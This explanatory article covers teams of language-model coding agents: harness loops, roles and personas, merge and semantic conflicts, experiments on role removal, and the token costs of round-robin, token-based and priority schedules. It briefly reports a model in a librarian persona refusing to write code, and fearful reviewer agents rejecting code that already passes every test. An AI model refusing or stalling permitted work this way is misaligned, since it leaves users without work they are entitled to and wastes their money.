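# Teams of language-model agents for software development: roles, turn schedules and coordination failures

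## What is a team of language-model agents for software development?

A team of language-model agents for software development is a group of AI programs that write, check and repair code together. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, a record of what has happened so far, and tools for tasks such as editing files and running tests. Whoever sets up the team usually gives the agents roles used in human teams, such as developer, reviewer and tester. The agents either act in an order set by a rule or work at the same time, in which case their changes have to fit together afterwards.

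Suppose an online shop's program contains a function, `parse_date`, which turns the text a customer types into a date. The function assumes the month comes first, as in American dates. A French customer who enters "03/04/2026" means 3 April, but the shop records 4 March. If the customer enters "31/12/2026", the program crashes because there is no month 31. Either a single agent or a team of three could make this small repair.

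### How one agent works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is an ordinary program that builds the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds back the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex step by step.

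The harness first assembles the prompt, the text that the model receives. For the date bug, the prompt holds general instructions, a list of available tools, a few facts about the machine, and the user's request to fix the wrong date on French orders. The model then either produces a final message or requests a tool call, such as a command that searches every file for `parse_date`. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

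An operation is a single action by an agent, such as an edit, a test run or a message. An agent that repairs `parse_date` might search for the function, open the file, change two lines, run the tests, get a failure message, change another line and run the tests again. The agent continues until the model replies with a message and no further request. A turn is the uninterrupted series of operations up to that point, and a trace is the full record of messages, operations and results.

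In Codex, the harness sends the entire history with every call, so this record is the agent's only memory of the job. When there are several agents, each one has access to what the others did only through text added to its prompt or results it finds in the files.

The record can't grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, the maximum number of text tokens in one call, counting both input and output. A text token is a short word or part of a word, the unit in which providers count and price text. (The full term distinguishes it from a completion token, which an agent uses to signal that its part of the work is finished.) A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes, and that may be enough to fill the window. Codex therefore compacts the record when it passes a certain length, replacing it with a shorter version, which can lose some detail.

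Length also costs money because each step resends everything before it, so the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce this cost by reusing earlier computation for the opening part of a prompt, up to the first token that differs from an earlier prompt. A developer and a reviewer have different instructions near the top of their prompts, so they can reuse little of each other's computation, and a team will often pay separately for each member that reads the same file.

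### Repositories, patches, tests and merges

The shop keeps its code in a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. Git is the most common program for managing repositories. A patch is a set of edits, such as deleted or inserted lines, that Git can apply to a copy of the code. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with the right answer, so passing tests show only that the code handles the cases they cover. One test for the date bug would give `parse_date` the date "03/04/2026" from a French order and check that it returns 3 April.

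Suppose two agents start from the same version of the code and each produce a patch. Merging means combining the two patches into one version. Git does this by comparing lines of text, without regard to what the code means. If the patches change the same line in different ways, for instance the line that splits the date at its slashes, Git cannot combine them automatically. This is called a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide what the line should be.

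A semantic conflict is harder to notice. Suppose the developer changes `parse_date` to return a date object, a structured value with a day, a month and a year, instead of text. Meanwhile, the tester is working from the old version and writes tests that expect text. The two patches touch different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the resulting program fails its tests.

Human programmers faced these problems long ago. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) lists the methods they developed in response: branches (separate lines of development within one repository), merging, continuous integration (running the tests automatically as changes come in) and code review. Teams of agents now draw on the same methods.

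### From one agent to three

Each agent in a team runs its own loop. An agent's role is the part it plays in the team, as set by its instructions and permitted actions. The developer may edit any file. The reviewer may read the developer's patch and comment on it, but has no editing tool. The tester may create test files and run them. The persona is the part of the instructions that tells the agent who it is, such as "you are a code reviewer". Permissions restrict an agent more reliably than a persona does, because an agent can ignore an instruction not to edit files, but it cannot edit them without an editing tool or some other way to write to disk.

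In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can define a role such as security reviewer once and reuse it, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. The definition includes instruction text, a list of tools and a choice of model. All the agents in a team may well run on the same model, in which case the reviewer differs from the developer only in its prompt and the tools it can use.

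To make the repair, the developer might swap day and month in `parse_date` and end its turn. The work then passes to the reviewer, a step called a hand-off. The reviewer searches the repository and finds that the shop's American invoices use the same function, so the fix for French dates has broken American ones. The work goes back to the developer, which adds a setting, `day_first`, that each caller can switch on, and the reviewer approves. The tester then writes and runs tests for both countries, and they pass. A stopping rule determines when the work ends. Here the team stops when the tests pass, but other teams might stop when the reviewer approves or after a set number of rounds. Some teams also have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the work and chooses which agent acts next, but three agents in a fixed order can do without one.

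### Four choices that define coordination

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, study agents that work for different developers in one repository. They describe a coordination strategy by its schedule, what each agent can observe, how agents communicate, and how their changes become one program. These four choices describe a team with a single common task equally well.

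The schedule determines when each agent acts and whether agents may act at the same time. For example, the developer, reviewer and tester could take turns in a repeating order, or the tester could begin writing tests while the developer is still editing. Microsoft's AutoDev, a framework from March 2024, defined round-robin, token-based and priority-based schedules.

Teams also differ in what each agent can see, independently of when it acts. The reviewer might receive only the finished patch, or the developer's whole trace, including abandoned attempts. Mediratta and colleagues vary this by showing an agent either the current files alone or the files plus the history of the other agent's edits. More information isn't obviously better. History can explain why a line looks the way it does, but it also takes up room in the context window.

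Agents may also have a channel for messages that are not code. In the experiments of Mediratta and colleagues, this is either a shared file that both agents append to or a separate inbox for each agent. One set of instructions lets the agents write whenever they like, and another requires them to announce each intended change and settle it with the other agent before continuing. In the date example, a single message that `parse_date` will now return a date object would prevent the semantic conflict, provided it reached the tester before the tester wrote the tests.

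The combination rule determines how separate patches become one program. Mediratta and colleagues use three rules: apply both sets of edits together, have Git merge them and count any merge conflict as a failure, or have a language model resolve the conflicts. A semantic conflict can remain under any of these rules, so the combined program still needs testing.

The four choices depend on one another. If the tester works after the developer in the same copy of the code, it finds the date object in the file and needs neither a message nor a merge. If both work at once, the new version of the function does not exist yet when the tester looks for it, so the tester has to learn about the change from a message, or the code has to be repaired after the merge.

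### Taking turns and working at once

At one end of the range, the agents take turns and share one record. They all edit the same workspace (one copy of the code), and each agent's prompt includes what the earlier agents wrote and did. The reviewer can see that the developer already considered swapping day and month everywhere, and why it decided against that. Only one agent edits at a time, although a later agent can still undo an earlier agent's work. The drawbacks are that two agents wait while the third acts, and that every turn lengthens the record the others have to read.

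At the other end, each agent has its own workspace and its own record, and all the agents run at once. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes a simple version at Anthropic, with sixteen agents and one central repository. Each agent copies the repository into its own workspace and claims a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, Git's synchronisation forces the second to pick another. Each agent then does its work, merges in what the others have finished in the meantime, sends the result to the central repository and removes its claim. Carlini used no orchestrator or message channel, so the agents could learn about one another only from the code, claims and notes in the repository.

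Many teams share some resources and keep others separate. In Claude Code's agent teams, the members run at the same time and keep separate records, but they have a mailbox, usually share a task list, and edit one workspace. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* therefore advises users to give each member a different set of files. For sessions outside such a team, the guide recommends Git worktrees, which give each session its own copy of the files.

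### From simulated companies to parallel coding agents

The teams of 2023 copied the organisation of a software company. In *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), pairs of agents designed, coded and tested software through conversation. In *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), five roles, from product manager to quality engineer, worked in sequence and passed on documents instead of chatting. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) traces the development from these systems to Magentic-One, in which a central orchestrator directs specialised agents, and then to recent agent teams and swarms. By 2026 some teams were much larger. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had set hundreds of agents to work on a web browser as an experiment. Cursor's own account, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes planners that create tasks, workers that carry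 them out, and a judge that decides after each cycle whether to continue. Carlini's team of sixteen agents, which wrote a compiler, followed in February. These later teams kept some division of roles, but they relied much more on branching and merging code, as human programmers do, than on imitating a company.

### Why people build teams

Specialisation is the oldest reason for using a team. An agent with one job can have short instructions and only the tools it needs. In Hong and colleagues' design, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. A team can also use a different model for each role, as Lin does.

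Another hope is that a separate reviewer will catch the developer's mistakes. A reviewer that starts with a fresh record doesn't have forty earlier operations in it that assume the month comes first in a date. But it may run on the same model as the developer, and so be prone to the same mistakes.

A team can also work faster than a single agent. One session can do only one thing at a time, as Carlini points out, and a large project contains many bugs that different agents could pursue at once. The time saved depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. In the date example, the tester can draft its tests early, but the reviewer can't start until the developer has written something.

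The last common reason is the limited context window. Qian and colleagues passed only the finished solution of each phase to the next, partly because models of the time could not hold the complete conversation. Claude Code can similarly send a helper agent to search through long logs and return a summary, which keeps the logs out of the main record. Windows have grown a lot since 2023, and Mediratta and colleagues gave one of their agents a window of a million tokens. The limit therefore matters less for small jobs than it used to. Summaries also leave things out, and if the developer hands over only its patch, the tester never learns which date formats the developer decided to ignore.

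A team of agents can form without anyone planning it. Two programmers, unaware of each other's work, may each send an agent into the same repository, one to fix French dates and the other to add support for times of day. Mediratta and colleagues call such settings "multi-agent by necessity" because the requests come from separate people and no single agent receives both.

When a single agent is also an option, the benefits of a team have to justify the extra tokens. Anthropic warns that agent teams use significantly more tokens than one session, and it recommends a single session or helpers within one for sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies. The date bug fits that description rather well. Any claim that a team helps therefore needs a single-agent baseline, the result of one agent doing the whole task. The fairest baseline lets that agent use as many tokens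 as the team did.

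## How are roles assigned, and do they improve the code?

A role can combine a persona, a set of permitted actions, and a duty to produce or check a particular piece of work. Agents usually get all three at once, often with an extra round of testing, so it is hard to tell which of these improves the code. The best-known experiments suggest that most of the improvement comes from running the code, making additional attempts, and telling agents what they must produce. Personas change how agents behave, but no persona in these experiments made code more correct across a range of models.

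### Persona, permissions and duty

For the `parse_date` bug, a user could write the developer's role like this:

```
Persona:      You are an experienced Python developer.
Permissions:  search, read and edit files; run tests
Duty:         Fix the bug in the report. Hand over a patch and a
              list of every function whose behaviour you changed.
```

The reviewer's role might be:

```
Persona:      You are a careful code reviewer.
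Permissions:  search and read files
Duty:         Find everything that calls a changed function. State
              whether the patch breaks it. Then approve the patch
              or return it with comments.
```

The reviewer would still find the American invoices if the user deleted its persona, because its duty requires the search. With only the persona, it would have to work out for itself what a careful reviewer does, and it might approve the patch after reading just the two changed lines.

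The harness enforces an agent's permissions. In Microsoft's AutoDev, for example, users set them in configuration files, separate from the agent's instructions. The agent's persona and duty are both text in the prompt, and the line between them isn't sharp. "You are a reviewer who checks everything that calls a changed function" is phrased as a persona but includes a duty. A researcher who deletes that sentence removes both, and so can't measure the effect of either one alone.

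### Casts fixed in advance

In a fixed cast, the designer writes the roles once and uses them for every task. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles in ChatDev: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. An agent's role may change from one phase to the next.

ChatDev builds new programs from short descriptions, such as a request for the board game Gomoku. Qian and colleagues split the work into a chain of five subtasks: design, two coding steps (writing and completion), and two testing steps (code review and system testing). In each pair of agents, the instructor states what to do next and the assistant proposes a solution.

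For the Gomoku game, the chief executive and the chief technology officer would first discuss what kind of program to build. A programmer would then write a first version and, in the next conversation, fill in any functions it had left as placeholders. After that, a reviewer would read the code and ask the programmer for changes. In the last conversation, a tester and the programmer would run the game and work through the error messages.

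Each agent's prompt states the goal of the subtask, the agent's role, its tools and the conditions for ending the conversation. The assistant can also ask the other agent for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a library, before it answers. When the two agents agree, the assistant marks its reply as the solution. The conversation also stops after two rounds that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

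Working in pairs keeps communication simple, because one agent sends requests and the other responds. But the reviewer exchanges messages only with the programmer, and receives only what is passed down the chain from the earlier design discussion.

Each role in MetaGPT has a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. Hong and colleagues also wrote standard operating procedures, which set the steps in each job and the format of its result. The agents exchange documents with set headings, which should lose less information than free conversation. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time someone passes it on.

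*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes how the cast works in MetaGPT's original code:

| Role | Waits for | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | A requirements document, with user stories and an analysis of competing products |
| Architect | The requirements document | A design, with a list of files and the interfaces between them |
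| Project manager | The design | A task list |
| Engineer | The task list | Code, one file at a time |
| Quality engineer | The code | Tests, which it runs and uses for debugging, for up to five rounds |

All messages go into a common pool, and each role subscribes to the kinds it needs. The architect starts when a requirements document appears, and never has to read a test report. Because no agent can start before its input exists, the documents each role must produce also determine the order of work.

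Hong and colleagues include a worked example, a small program that displays the colour under the mouse pointer. The product manager's document contains goals, user stories and notes on five competing programs. The architect chooses the software libraries and names four files. The engineer writes one of these, `color_picker.py`, and the quality engineer writes tests for it. The tests check that the picker starts out black and that it returns a colour stored in it. They don't check whether the program can pick up a colour from the screen, which the user stories require.

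The evidence on whether documents work better than conversation is contradictory, because each research group found its own system better. Hong and colleagues had people rate programs from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless), and MetaGPT averaged 3.75 against 2.25 for ChatDev. Qian and colleagues ran both systems on GPT-3.5 and found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, against 41% of MetaGPT's. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, and the model matters too. In a separate test on five tasks, MetaGPT's rating dropped from 3.8 with GPT-4 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5.

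### Casts chosen for each task

When roles are fixed, every task goes through the same specialists, even a two-line fix to a date function that doesn't need a product manager. Some systems therefore choose the roles after reading the task.

In *Optimizing LLM-Based Multi-Agent System with Textual Feedback* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a recruiter agent assigns the roles. Its prompt contains the task and nine numbered role descriptions adapted from ChatDev. The roles include a programmer, a code reviewer and a software test engineer, but also a head of human resources and a chief creative officer. The recruiter answers with a list of numbers and no explanation. It has to put the programmer first and can't pick a role twice. Since each team has three members, the recruiter only decides which two of the other eight roles will comment on the programmer's work.

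The programmer writes a solution, both reviewers comment on it, and the programmer revises it once. Each reviewer's prompt combines a persona from the pool with the same request for specific feedback based only on the reviewer's own expertise. The recruiter's choice of reviewers changes only the personas, not what the agents are able to do. For example, the pool describes the test engineer as someone who runs test programs, but every agent in this design only receives and returns text.

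In *MAGIS* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a manager agent writes the roles. MAGIS changes existing repositories in response to issues, which are bug reports or feature requests that people post on GitHub. An agent called the repository custodian first ranks the files by how well their words match the issue, then discards those that seem irrelevant. The manager defines a task for each remaining file and writes a description of a developer suited to it.

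The manager and the developers then hold a kick-off meeting, in which they speak in turn. In one example, some database updates in Django, a toolkit for building websites, failed if a table's name was already in quotation marks. The manager, named Oliver CodeLead, led a meeting with a "Django Database Specialist" and a developer named Alex Rossini, and they agreed that the specialist would change the code before Alex Rossini wrote the tests. Developers can adjust their own role descriptions after such a meeting, and the manager writes the plan as a program that the system executes.

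Each developer also writes the role of its own quality-assurance engineer. The developer picks the lines to change and writes replacements, and the engineer reads the resulting patch. The engineer returns the patch with comments until it approves a version or the pair reaches a fixed limit. Every developer follows the same steps, whatever the manager calls it. The Django Database Specialist has a different description, file and task from Alex Rossini, but no special database tools.

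### What happens when researchers remove a role

The usual way to test a role is to run the team without it, but removing an agent usually changes other things too, which makes the result harder to interpret. The team also makes fewer model calls, and it may lack a document or a set of tests that other agents relied on.

Qian and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of role wording alone. They deleted the roles from the prompts of all their agents, which ran on GPT-3.5. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, and an overall quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.221. The score multiplies the share of programs that ran by the share without placeholders and by a measure of how closely the code matches the request. Nothing else they removed lowered this score as much. A team that kept its roles but stopped after writing the first version of the code, with no completion, review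 or testing, still scored 0.251.

The deleted text contained instructions as well as personas, so this is weaker evidence for personas than it looks. One programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote programs that worked only from the command line. A reviewer's role mentioned careful bug detection, and without it the reviewer's comments became so general that the programmer changed little. The role text clearly affected GPT-3.5's output, but the experiment doesn't show whether "you are a reviewer" helped or only "look for bugs" did.

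Hong and colleagues started with an engineer alone and added other roles one at a time. The engineer's programs scored 1.0 on the four-point scale, meaning they didn't work. The score rose to 2.0 when a product manager was added, to 2.5 with an architect, and to 4.0 with a project manager. The number of corrections a person had to make fell from 10 to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39.

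These averages cover only two tasks. Each new role also added a new document and more calls to the model, and Hong and colleagues did not test having one engineer write the requirements and design before coding. The documents could therefore have produced the entire gain without any job titles.

The same paper contains better evidence on testing. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python exercises, each with tests. MetaGPT solved 85.9% of them with GPT-4, compared with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone. The team solved 81.7% when the engineer could not run its code and try again, which it was otherwise allowed to do up to three times. Hong and colleagues also report in their appendix that GPT-4 alone averaged 81.2% over five runs when they used a small program to extract the code from its answers. That is less than one exercise below the team's score without retries.

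On HumanEval, the roles and documents added almost nothing, and nearly all of the advantage over a well-run single model came from running the code and retrying. This isn't too surprising, since a ten-line function doesn't need a separate role to design it. In larger projects, running the code raised the rating only from 3.67 to 3.75, but it cut human corrections from 2.25 to 0.83 per program. The engineer had the same persona in both conditions. The change gave it permission to run code, tests to run and additional attempts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

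Tao and colleagues tested MAGIS on 574 issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from twelve popular Python projects. A patch resolves an issue if it passes the tests for the requested change and doesn't break what worked before. The hints in the table are comments people made on GitHub before the first attempt at a fix. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Configuration | Patches that Git could apply | Issues resolved | Resolved, as a share of applied patches |
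|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 13.24% | 1.74% | 13% |
| MAGIS | 97.39% | 13.94% | 14% |
| MAGIS without quality assurance | 92.71% | 10.63% | 11% |
| MAGIS without hints | 94.25% | 10.28% | 11% |
| MAGIS without either | 91.99% | 8.71% | 9% |

The MAGIS team resolved eight times as many issues as GPT-4 alone. But GPT-4 alone had to write its patches in the format that Git requires, and Git couldn't apply most of them. In MAGIS, the developer agent writes only the replacement lines, and Git generates the patch. Among patches that Git could apply, GPT-4 alone did about as well as the full team. This comparison is somewhat unfair to MAGIS, because GPT-4 may have produced valid patches mainly for the easier issues. Even so, a large part of the eightfold gain probably came from a better way of editing files, which a single agent could use just as well.

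The quality-assurance role accounts for 19 of the 80 issues that the full team resolved with hints, and 9 of the 59 it resolved without them. The agent in this role reads patches but doesn't run any code, so testing can't explain the difference. Extra attempts could explain it, since each rejection gives the developer another try. Tao and colleagues didn't run a fair control, which would let the developer reread and revise its own patch equally often.

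Stronger models may depend less on specialized roles. *AdaCoder* (2025) describes a team of agents that writes single functions. Removing the prompt engineer, which plans how to approach the problem, lowered performance by 17% on average, and removing the debugging specialist lowered it by 10%. Losing the prompt engineer hurt the small model CodeLlama-Python-7B most, lowering its performance by 23%, and hurt GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o least. *AdaCoder* attributes this to the stronger models already being good at writing code and to GPT-4o making fewer simple errors. If that is right, the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overstate how much the same roles would help the models of 2026.

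A newer model can still depend on a role that runs tests. *TraceDev* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to turn written requirements into programs. Without the tester, its success rate dropped to 13.9%, the lowest of all the variants. Removing the tester also ended the cycle in which two agents wrote tests, ran them and repaired the code, so the resulting programs could look complete but fail when run. Without the validator, an agent that looks for requirements with no matching code, coverage of the requirements fell from 55% to 40%. Both roles mainly check work, and nothing in these results suggests that their names mattered.

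### Changing the duty and keeping the persona

Shen and colleagues provide a rare case in which the persona stayed the same while the duty changed. Their system improves prompts automatically. After the team has written a program, a critic assesses it on one criterion, such as how well it handles unexpected input. A locator agent then decides which team members caused the problems, and an optimiser agent rewrites only the sentences in their instructions that describe the duty.

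The optimiser worked through five practice tasks for each criterion, and Shen and colleagues then tested the new prompts on 100 other tasks. With the best method, the score for test coverage rose from 0.32 to 7.81 out of 10. The programmer's original instructions didn't mention tests, so it rarely wrote any. On average, lines of comments and documentation rose from about 4 to 20, and style guide violations fell from 6.6 to 3.2. Functionality, or whether the program does everything the user asked for, improved much less, from 6.90 to 7.26.

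An explicit duty therefore strongly affects whatever it names. The effect on correctness is less certain, because GPT-4 wrote the programs and also judged their functionality and test coverage, by reading the code without running it. The extra comments aren't necessarily useful either. The method also produced a prompt, meant for any kind of software, that instructed the programmer to support different sports and player positions, which the optimiser had evidently copied from a practice task.

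### Changing the persona and keeping the rest

Personas became popular before researchers tested them carefully. The literature review in *Principled Personas* (2025) found 170 papers on personas and role-play in a major archive of language research, but only nine that used personas explicitly to improve performance. According to the review, most earlier work did not measure the separate effects of a persona's relevant and irrelevant details.

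*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) lists three goals that researchers have set for persona prompts: an expert persona should improve performance, irrelevant details about the persona should not reduce it, and relevant details should show in the output. A persona can meet the third goal and still fail the first two.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested personas on single agents, giving two leading models twelve programming tasks. The prompt contained either no persona, a minimalist engineer, a thorough engineer or a research librarian, and each combination ran five times. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. On Claude Opus, the minimalist engineer wrote 30% less and the thorough engineer wrote more, as their descriptions would suggest, but neither was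 correct more often.

Claude Opus did worse as a librarian, with average correctness falling from 0.92 to 0.67. It added a disclaimer in character to 55 of its 60 responses, and 12 responses contained no code. If those 12 scored zero and would otherwise have been average, they account for about 0.18 of the 0.25 drop. The model could still program, but in those responses it played a librarian who lacked the skill. Salomon and colleagues added the librarian analysis after seeing the data, so it is more tentative than the rest, and the effects of personas differed between the two models. A recruiter agent could also give coding to an unsuitable role, such as a head of human resources in its pool, which is perhaps why Shen and colleagues reserved the coding for the programmer.

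*Agents with Feelings?* (Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed, 2026) reports the largest test of personas in teams. The experiment varied only the personality and emotion in each agent's description, keeping the roles, permissions, tests and maximum number of rounds fixed. A planner, an implementer and a reviewer worked on 282 programming problems. The harness ran each solution on public tests and gave the results to the reviewer, which could ask for up to three revisions. A solution counted as correct only if it also passed private tests that the agents never saw.

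Each of the 54 profiles combined a personality with one of five emotions or none. The personality was either high or low in each of conscientiousness, openness and extraversion, or neutral in all three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each profile into a description of 120 to 180 words for each role. An angry planner with low conscientiousness, for example, was described as decisive and impatient. Four open-weight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, then played the roles.

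The share of problems solved differed by 7 to 11 percentage points between the best and worst profiles, depending on the model. The best profile also varied by model. It was entirely neutral for Llama 8B, happy for Mistral 24B and sad for Qwen 32B, the largest of the four models. Rankings of the profiles were almost uncorrelated between models (the mean correlation was 0.05).

Ding and colleagues also compared the profiles with a baseline, for which they asked each model which profile best described its usual behaviour and gave the team that one. On the smallest model, 38 of the 54 profiles beat the baseline. On Qwen 32B, the most capable model in the study, a profile was much more likely to hurt than to help. Only one beat the baseline at solving problems, with 124 solved against 122, and none did on the second task, writing comments on other people's code.

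Giving each agent its own profile helped slightly, if at all. Ding and colleagues took the three best profiles for each model and tried every combination of them across the roles. With three of the models, the best mixture solved one to three more programming problems than the best shared profile. With the smallest model, it solved one fewer. Differences this small could easily be chance, especially since they picked the best of many combinations using the same 282 problems on which they reported the scores. Each profile also had only one description per role, so an effect of the wording could be mistaken for an effect of the personality.

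Every team in the study has a persona, since even the baseline includes a description. The study therefore shows that the wrong persona can do damage, but not whether the right one is better than none. A useful follow-up would delete the personality description from such a team and keep its duties, permissions and tests the same.

The profiles had a more consistent effect on how the agents worked together. Teams with high conscientiousness revised their code in 75% of cases, against 58% for teams with low conscientiousness, and used about 31% more text tokens, but had slightly lower odds of solving a problem. Similarly, fearful reviewers asked for changes to code that already passed every test in 13% of cases, compared with 4% for happy reviewers. In the online shop, a fearful reviewer might keep sending back a `day_first` setting that already works, and the shop would pay for each extra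 round of edits.

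## How do round-robin, token-based and priority-based schedules work?

A schedule determines which agent acts when, which affects how many extra rounds the company running the agents pays for. *AutoDev* (Tufano, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines three types. A round-robin schedule gives each agent a set number of operations in a repeating order. A token-based schedule lets an agent continue until it signals that its part is finished. A priority-based schedule calls the agents in order of rank.

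Tufano and colleagues defined each schedule only briefly and never compared them, but we can work out by hand how they affect a small job. In the example below, round-robin takes more operations than the token-based schedule and about twice as much reading, but the reviewer sees the developer's first edits sooner.

### How AutoDev carries out an operation

AutoDev is a harness for one or more agents that share a repository and a single record, the conversation. The user's configuration files set the number of agents and each agent's responsibilities and permissions. For example, the developer agent might be allowed to commit changes locally but not push them to the central repository. The user then states the objective, such as fixing the dates on French orders.

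The conversation manager keeps the record and decides when the job ends. The agent scheduler picks the next agent and passes it the record. A tools library defines the commands, and an evaluation environment runs them inside a Docker container, which isolates them from the rest of the user's machine.

Suppose the scheduler calls the developer. The developer's model replies with a command to write new text into lines 12 and 13 of the file that contains `parse_date`. A parser in the conversation manager checks that the command exists, has the right arguments and is one the developer is allowed to use. If the check fails, the manager adds an error message to the record and leaves the repository unchanged. Otherwise the evaluation environment makes the edit, and the manager adds the outcome to the record, sometimes as a summary. The scheduler can then call the developer again or move on to another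 agent.

Agents communicate through three further commands. `talk` sends a message in ordinary language to the other agents or the user, and `ask` requests feedback from the user. `stop` ends the whole job when the agents have reached the goal or can't get any further. The manager can also end the job if it reaches the user's limit on rounds or text tokens, or if something goes wrong.

A token-based team needs a completion token that ends only the agent's turn, separate from the `stop` command. If the developer used `stop` to finish its own part, the job would end before the reviewer had read the patch. Tufano and colleagues mention a completion token but don't list a command for it.

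### The three rules

In a round-robin schedule, the designer gives each agent a quota of operations:

```
repeat until the job ends:
    for each agent, in a fixed order:
        repeat up to quota[agent] times:
            the agent carries out one operation
```

The words "up to" are an interpretation. Tufano and colleagues write that each agent executes a predetermined number of operations, which could also mean that it must execute all of them.

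A token-based schedule changes only the inner loop:

```
repeat until the job ends:
    for each agent, in a fixed order:
        repeat:
            the agent carries out one operation
        until the agent issues a completion token
```

In a token-based schedule, the agent ends its own turn by emitting a completion token, whereas in round-robin the harness ends the turn when the agent reaches its quota. The definition doesn't specify who acts after a completion token, and a fixed order is the simplest assumption. The two schedules can coincide, because if round-robin quotas are large and agents may stop early, turns last exactly as long under both.

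The definition of the priority-based schedule is the least complete. The scheduler starts agents according to their rank, but Tufano and colleagues don't say whether it checks the ranks again after each operation. If it doesn't, the ranks only determine the starting order:

```
sort the agents by rank
for each agent, from highest to lowest:
    the agent works until its turn ends
```

This version still needs a rule for ending a turn, which can be a quota or a completion token. If the scheduler does recheck the ranks, the rule is quite different:

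```
repeat until the job ends:
    find the agents that have work to do
    the highest-ranked of them carries out one operation
```

In a priority-based schedule, as soon as a high-ranked agent has work to do, it can interrupt a lower-ranked one. The harness therefore needs a way to detect whether an agent has work. For a reviewer, it could check whether any files have changed since the last review.

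Swarms' *Group Chat*, an older guide to a framework for building agent teams, uses "priority" in another sense. Its priorities are weights, and an agent with a higher weight is more likely, but not certain, to speak next.

### A job that needs seven operations

Suppose the developer needs five operations to fix the French dates. It edits `parse_date`, then updates the order form, the delivery page, the confirmation email and the documentation. The reviewer needs one operation to read the finished patch, and the tester needs one to run the tests.

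With a token-based schedule, the developer carries out its five operations, then the reviewer and the tester carry out one each, so the job takes seven. If a round-robin schedule instead gives the developer two operations per round and the others one each, the first two rounds take four operations each and leave the developer with one edit to make. In the third round, the developer makes that edit, the reviewer reads the finished patch, and the tester runs the tests. The job takes eleven operations, including four by the reviewer and tester before the patch was complete.

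The difference in reading is larger, because each operation requires the model to read the whole record again. Suppose the record starts at 2,000 text tokens and every operation adds 500. The first operation then reads 2,000 text tokens, the second reads 2,500, and operation number *k* reads 2,000 + 500(*k* − 1). The total for *N* operations is:

```
2000N + 500 × N(N − 1)/2
```

This gives 14,000 + 10,500 = 24,500 text tokens for the token-based schedule and 22,000 + 27,500 = 49,500 for round-robin. Round-robin needs 57% more operations but twice as much reading, since every extra operation also lengthens the record that all later operations read.

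The table adds the priority-based schedules. D, R and T stand for one operation by the developer, the reviewer and the tester.

| Schedule | Order of operations | Operations | Text tokens read | Developer operations before the first review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin, with quotas of 2, 1 and 1 | DDRT DDRT DRT | 11 | 49,500 | 2 |
| Token-based | DDDDD R T | 7 | 24,500 | 5 |
| Priority, one pass: developer, reviewer, tester | DDDDD R T | 7 | 24,500 | 5 |
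| Priority, rechecked: reviewer, developer, tester | DR DR DR DR DR T | 11 | 49,500 | 1 |
| Priority, rechecked: reviewer, tester, developer | DRT DRT DRT DRT DRT | 15 | 82,500 | 1 |

In the last two rows, any new edit is assumed to count as work for the reviewer. In the last row, it also counts as work for the tester. If only a finished patch counted, both schedules would take seven operations, the same as the token-based one. The rule for deciding whether an agent has work can therefore matter more than the agents' ranks.

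### How far the reading costs carry over to real teams

The example simplifies several things, some of which favour one schedule. For example, it assumes that a turn with nothing to do adds as much to the record as a real edit. If the reviewer and tester could pass without adding text, the agents would read 38,500 text tokens under round-robin instead of 49,500. The reviewer and tester would still have to read the record to find out they had nothing to do.

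The example also assumes that completion tokens require no extra model calls. In AutoDev's single-agent tests, the `stop` command took a separate model call, though with very little output. If each of the three agents needs a separate call to signal completion, the token-based total rises to 39,500. Round-robin needs only one such signal, to end the job, which brings its total to 57,000. Tufano and colleagues suggest combining `stop` with another command to avoid the extra call, and the same could work for completion tokens.

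Caching reduces the price of rereading text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, text the provider has already processed costs a tenth of the normal input price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Prompts differ between roles, so an agent gets this discount only on text it has already read itself.

In the example, 13,500 of the 24,500 text tokens in the token-based schedule are new to the agent that reads them, compared with 19,500 of 49,500 in round-robin. With caching, round-robin's input would cost about one and a half times as much as the token-based schedule's, instead of twice as much, at the prices for Claude Opus 5.5, including the surcharge for storing text. However, *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that the model still processes the same number of text tokens in each call.

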